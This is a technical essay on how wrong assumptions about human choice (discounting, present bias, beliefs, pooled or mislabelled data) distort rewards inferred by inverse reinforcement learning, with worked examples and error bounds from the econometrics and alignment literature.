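Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. We observe only the behaviour. Suppose a manager always replaces worn machines and always keeps fresh ones. At least four descriptions fit:

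- The manager plans well and has the rewards we have assumed all along.
- The manager would act this way whatever the rewards were, and every reward is zero.
- The manager looks only at immediate rewards, and each recorded action earns 1 while the alternative earns nothing.
- The manager always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and each recorded action earns −1.

Under the last description, the manager hates everything in the log, so a helpful planner would do the opposite of what the manager did. Watching the manager in more environments may not show which description is right, because each one can be extended to cover the new environments. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy the learner picks, there is a reward under which that policy's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

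Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible description is not the simplest, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. The second and third descriptions need little more than the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic one must also include the person's biases. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so the opposite reward is about as simple as the right one. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language.

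The argument rules out learning preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but the assumptions needed may be modest. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions" and point out that people must already share some, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The softmax rule is one such assumption. Under it, people more often choose what they value more, which excludes the manager who hates everything.

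A guarantee can still hold under a weaker assumption about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider people who, in every state, take every action sometimes and the best action most often. A learner who wrongly assumes that these people apply the softmax rule to the action values of the best policy still recovers a reward with the same best policies as their true reward. This requires unlimited data and the correct discount factor and dynamics. The resulting policy takes the person's most common action in each state, so we could copy it without inferring a reward.

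Other evidence helps too. Rust asked Zurcher which replacement curve described him. We could also watch people in tasks where we already know the reward, such as bets for money, to see how they plan.

### A wrong noise scale

In the dynamic discrete choice model, people also take their own future shocks into account. Skalse and Abate prove that in this model the ranking of policies stays correct when the assumed noise scale is wrong, but not when the choice rule is wrong in any other way. Choices determine rewards only relative to the scale of the shocks, so a wrong scale multiplies every inferred reward by the same number and doesn't need to be corrected.

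Assuming the wrong scale for the shocks matters once we combine inferred rewards with amounts from other sources. If the true scale is 2 and we assume 1, the inferred rewards are half their true size, so a new tax of 0.5 gets twice the weight it should. DCPPO's bound still holds with the wrong scale if the rewards divided by the true scale lie between 0 and 1.

### A short-sighted manager read as a far-sighted one

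Suppose that, in the two-period example, an installation fee of 0.7 lowers the reward for replacing a machine in the first period from 0.2 to −0.5. The manager considers only the current period's reward (γ = 0) and replaces a worn machine 38 percent of the time. We know the rewards for replacing, but we wrongly assume γ = 1.

The choices in period 2 are the same as before, so we correctly infer that a fresh machine is then worth 1.371 and a worn one 0.798. Under our assumption, replacing in period 1 has an action value of −0.5 + 1.371 = 0.871. The log-odds of replacing are −0.5, so keeping must have an action value of 0.871 + 0.5 = 1.371. Subtracting the worn machine's period 2 value of 0.798 leaves an immediate reward of 0.57 for keeping it, when the true reward is 0. The error arises because the manager ignores the future, which we misinterpret as a preference for keeping worn machines.

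| | True rewards | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Return from replacing, then keeping | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Return from keeping, then replacing | 0.20 | 0.77 |

A planner who trusts the inferred rewards keeps the machine and loses 0.3. With 100 machines in each situation, the planner picks the worse plan about nine times in ten and avoids it otherwise only because of sampling error. With 1,000 machines, the planner picks the worse plan more than 99.9 percent of the time.

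The remedy is to find a restriction that determines γ, such as two situations with equal rewards and different prospects. Even a rough idea of γ can help. In this example, the recommendation changes at an assumed discount factor of 0.52, so evidence that the manager's discount factor is below 0.5 would be enough to choose correctly.

We can also calculate the effect of a wrong γ on DCPPO from the reward formula, though the result is not a published theorem. An error of Δ in γ shifts the inferred reward at step h by Δ times the next state's expected value, which lies between 0 and H − h. These shifts all have the same sign and add up to at most ΔH(H − 1)/2 over a trajectory. The learned policy's loss therefore exceeds DCPPO's bound by at most that amount, apart from small changes to the range of rewards. For ten steps and Δ = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.45.

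### Present bias

Some people give extra weight to the present without being impatient about later delays. The usual model multiplies every future reward by a factor b below 1, on top of ordinary discounting by γ. Suppose b = 0.5 and γ = 1, and a person can have 0.6 next period or 1 the period after. Today these are worth 0.3 and 0.5, so the person plans to wait. A period later, the 0.6 is available immediately and the 1 is still worth 0.5, so the person takes the 0.6. Economists call people sophisticated if they foresee such reversals and naive if they don't.

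No single discount factor describes this person. Their choices between now and next period suggest γ = 0.5, those between now and two periods ahead suggest 0.71, and those between two future dates suggest 1. An analyst who fits one discount factor gets a value in between and attributes the behaviour it doesn't explain to tastes. The problem is probably common, since *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) credits Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue with showing that data often reject ordinary discounting in favour of present bias.

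The natural remedy is to put b into the model. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang extend Hotz and Miller's method to people who are present-biased and possibly naive. They apply it to women's decisions about mammograms, which involve time and discomfort now for a benefit later, and report evidence of both present bias and naivety.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that choices can determine b for sophisticated people facing a deadline, because choice probabilities change as the deadline approaches. Roughly, if the rewards stay the same over time, choices in the last period reveal the rewards, choices one period earlier reveal the weight on the next period, and choices before that reveal whether the weight keeps falling. For models that rely on pairs of situations with equal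 rewards, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov find in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the data usually determine both discount factors but that precise estimates are hard to get.

These results concern identification and estimation and don't bound the loss of a learned policy. The imprecision matters to a planner because an error in b affects the inferred reward much as an error in γ does.

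### Mistaken beliefs about what happens next

The reward formula subtracts the future value that the person expected. If the person was wrong about the dynamics, we should calculate that value using the dynamics they believed, even though we plan with the true ones.

In this example, the installation fee stays the same, but the manager has γ = 1 and believes that every replaced machine will be fresh. In fact, poor parts leave half of them worn. The manager replaces worn machines 52 percent of the time. If we assume that the manager knows about the parts, we explain these replacements by inferring a reward of −0.29 for keeping a worn machine. Replacing first then appears better than keeping first, with an expected return of 0.10 against −0.09. The true expected return from keeping first is 0.20, so we lose 0.10 by following the inferred reward. We would have found the right reward and plan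 if we had used the manager's belief to infer the reward and the true dynamics to plan.

DCPPO makes this mistake automatically, because its second stage estimates the reward from the next states that actually occurred. If the person's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most D (half the sum of the absolute differences), the same reasoning as for γ gives an extra loss of at most DH(H − 1). For ten steps and D = 0.05, the bound is 4.5 out of a possible 10.

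*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites psychological studies in which people underestimated the inertia of moving objects and overestimated their control over chance. It also reports that Reddy and colleagues improved the inferred rewards by learning people's beliefs explicitly. We have to learn these beliefs from something other than the choices we want to explain, because any belief about the dynamics fits those choices perfectly when paired with a suitable reward. We could ask people what they expect, or watch them pursue a goal we know.

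### Several people in one record

Li and colleagues assume that one person produced the whole log. Suppose instead that the log covers two managers, with the same number of machines from each. Both managers always keep a fresh machine, which wears out after a month. In any month, the first manager replaces a worn machine with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1.

| Months since the machine wore out | Replacement rate in the pooled log |
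|---|---|
| 0 | 77% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 15% |

Neither manager considers how long a machine has been worn. The replacement rate falls because the first manager replaces worn machines sooner, so those that remain are increasingly the second manager's. Fitting a model with a single decision-maker would yield a reward for keeping old machines, and a planner using that reward might leave the oldest machines in place. Rust suspected something similar when last month's decisions helped to predict this month's.

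If the log records who made each decision, we can fit a model for each manager. The first manager replaces about nine in ten worn machines and the second about one in ten, so ten decisions about worn machines are nearly always enough to tell them apart. DCPPO's theorem then applies to each manager separately, with n counting only that manager's trajectories.

When individual records are too short, economists assume a small number of types and estimate each type's share and preferences. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* does this for households offered insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Orissa, India. Its three types are people who discount in the ordinary way, sophisticated present-biased people and naive present-biased people. An estimated two-thirds of the sample, or slightly more, had inconsistent time preferences. The paper gives conditions under which the data determine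 the share of every type, but the data only narrow naive people's preferences to a set of possibilities. A planner would have to check that the policy does well under all of them.

Separating the types leaves open whose reward the planner should pursue. Hong and colleagues list this among the general problems of reward learning.

### What the person saw and the record omits

Rawat and Rust interpret the shocks as omitted information, which makes choices look random. This information does no harm as long as it is new each period and unrelated to what happens next. If it predicts the next state, it biases estimates of both the dynamics and the reward.

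Suppose half of all worn machines have a crack that the manager can see but doesn't log. Cracked machines break down if kept, and sound ones do not. The manager replaces 95 percent of the cracked machines and 20 percent of the sound ones. Only 6 percent of the worn machines the manager kept broke down, so keeping a worn machine looks safe. But if a planner kept every worn machine, half would break down. The manager kept more than 40 percent of the worn machines, so the log seems to cover this action well, and a pessimistic planner would apply only a small penalty.

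As with shocks that reflect real information, the remedies are to record what the manager looked at or to leave the decision to the manager.

The record may also omit which options were available. Return to the original two-period example without the fee, with γ = 1, and suppose that half the time no spare machine is in stock in the first period. A manager who replaces 68 percent of worn machines when a spare is in stock then replaces 34 percent overall. If we assume that a spare was always available, we infer a reward of 1.43 for keeping a worn machine. Keeping the machine in the first period then appears to return 1.63, compared with 1.2 for replacing it, so we keep it even when there is a spare and lose 1 out of a possible 1.2.

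*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not assess a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that does not account for this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst in the set of options the robot assumes they had. The robot still treats that choice as the best, and so learns a reward nearly opposite to the true one. Some mistakes about the options do much less damage than others, and the paper suggests deliberately erring towards those.

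### How much error can a learner tolerate?

Two groups of researchers have studied this question in general and reached different conclusions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how differently two rewards rank policies. The distance it uses is 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 for most unrelated rewards. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses only a small share of the range of returns under the other.

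By this measure, a learner can tolerate an error in the choice rule exactly when the person behaves as the model says someone with a slightly different reward would. Many small errors fail this test. Skalse and Abate have since proved that however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true reward, unless actions have no effect on the next state. The same holds for small errors in the dynamics. In 2022 they had presumed that a discount factor close to the true one would give a similar ranking of policies.

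Their explanation uses an agent who can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Suppose arriving at the stop gives a reward of 0.95x and leaving it one period later gives a reward of −x. For an agent with γ = 0.95, these two rewards cancel out. If we know the reward for leaving but assume γ = 0.96, we infer that the reward for arriving is 0.96x. A planner who uses this estimate but discounts by 0.95 then overvalues the stop by 0.01x. If going straight is really better by 1, the error changes the plan once x exceeds 100.

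So the result depends on allowing very large rewards that nearly cancel. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a known reference action, the extra loss is at most the amounts calculated above. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

They also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed choice probabilities can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. This is easiest to see for someone who barely cares which action they take. Tiny rewards and the same rewards with their signs reversed both lead to nearly even choices, so a small error in the probabilities can make one look like the other. But choosing the wrong policy for such a person loses very little, measured in shock units. The result is therefore less serious than it sounds for the guarantees here, which bound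 the loss itself rather than the loss as a share of the possible range.

Hong and colleagues instead ask how far the inferred reward parameters θ̃ can be from the true ones θ*. They begin with a worst case in which actions are continuous. For any finite dataset and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but whose inferred parameters are very far from the true ones. The construction changes the person's probabilities at the recorded actions. Because actions are continuous, each change can cover so narrow a range that it hardly affects the overall distribution, but it completely changes which reward fits the data best.

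Real people are unlikely to have biases aimed at our dataset, so Hong and colleagues look for conditions that exclude such cases. They assume that the logarithm of every choice probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, for both the person and the model. This means it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. They then prove that

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence of the model from the person's choices.

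The squared reward error is therefore at most proportional to the error in the model, averaged over the states that the person visits. Further results bound the divergence when the person has the wrong dynamics or discount factor. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51, the divergence is at most 0.16. If the discount factors are instead 0.95 and 0.96, the bound is 20, which is too large to be useful.

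The constant c reintroduces the exponential factor from the bounds for correct models. For a single choice between two actions, 2/c is about 300 if their values can differ by up to 5, and about 44,000 if they can differ by up to 10. Concavity can also fail altogether, as in a simple navigation problem from Hong and colleagues.

Their theorem bounds the error in the reward, not the loss of a policy, and they explain that a new environment could magnify a small disagreement between rewards. The theorem also assumes that the data determine a unique reward, which recorded choices don't do without outside knowledge. Skalse and Abate object to its measure of distance between rewards, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

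### What the experiments show

Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of human choice led to small errors in the inferred reward in all of their simulated tests. The first tests used three grid worlds, where a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal of unknown worth. Some of these simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In the second set, the simulated person steered a lunar lander, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Some of these pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

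They also recorded ten people playing the lander game. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then gave the learner a series of models, each closer to that policy than the last. The learner inferred the landing site more accurately as the models got closer.

The results are encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, so the learner could not fit a bias by assigning false rewards to many different states. The human test also uses an average of ten players as the ground truth.

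*Human irrationality* (2021) compares a learner who knows the person's bias with one who always assumes noisy rationality. In random decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model did far more harm than any difference between the biases. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner who assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good. Hong and colleagues add that inference can even be more accurate with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one if the learner knows the type of bias. They also report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from demonstrations on similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

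Human behaviour differs detectably from data generated by the standard models, according to a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that Skalse and Abate cite. But a good fit to choices is weak evidence for a dynamic discrete choice model, because the model can fit any choices if we don't restrict the rewards. If we impose more restrictions than we need, we can test the assumptions. For example, if we assume that rewards are equal within each of two pairs of situations, and the two pairs imply incompatible discount factors, at least one assumption is wrong.

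### Errors in recorded comparisons

Trajectory comparisons do not depend on the person's discount factor if judges add up rewards, but they can also mislead when judges do not choose as the model says. Suppose a judge presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time. Under the logistic model, we would then estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.78 and a true gap of 5 as 2.14. Large gaps shrink proportionally more, which can make a risky plan look better than a safe one. For example, a plan that beats a safe one by 1 four times in five and falls short by 5 the rest of the time is worse by 0.2 on average. The mislabelled comparisons make it appear better by 0.19, and collecting more of them does not correct the error.

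If we know the error rate ρ, we can replace the logistic curve σ(x) with ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(x). Wang and Zhou's 2026 theorem allows any increasing preference curve, so it gives a finite-sample guarantee for the policy learned with this correction. The corrected curve is flatter, which raises κ by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ). At an error rate of 10 percent, we need about 56 percent more comparisons. We can estimate the error rate by including some questions with known answers, but the theorem assumes the curve is known and doesn't account for errors in it.

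Pooling judges creates a different distortion. Suppose 60 percent of judges value plan B above plan A by 2, and the other 40 percent value A above B by 4. On average, A is worth 0.4 more, but it wins only 46 percent of the comparisons, so a model that assumes a single judge ranks B slightly higher. This happens because the logistic curve flattens, so a strong preference affects the win rate little more than a moderate one.

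Deliberate corruption is harder to correct because we can't assume it is spread evenly. If plan C appears in only 1 percent of the comparisons, someone who can change 1 percent of the labels controls everything we learn about C. More data from the same source does not help, and the pessimistic methods fail too, because the data contain a large and consistent set of wins for C. A more cautious planner could keep every reward that fits the labels after any 1 percent of them are discarded. C would then get its worst possible score, and the planner would choose a plan with broader support. Wang and Zhou's guarantee does not cover this change, since it assumes every label follows the preference curve.
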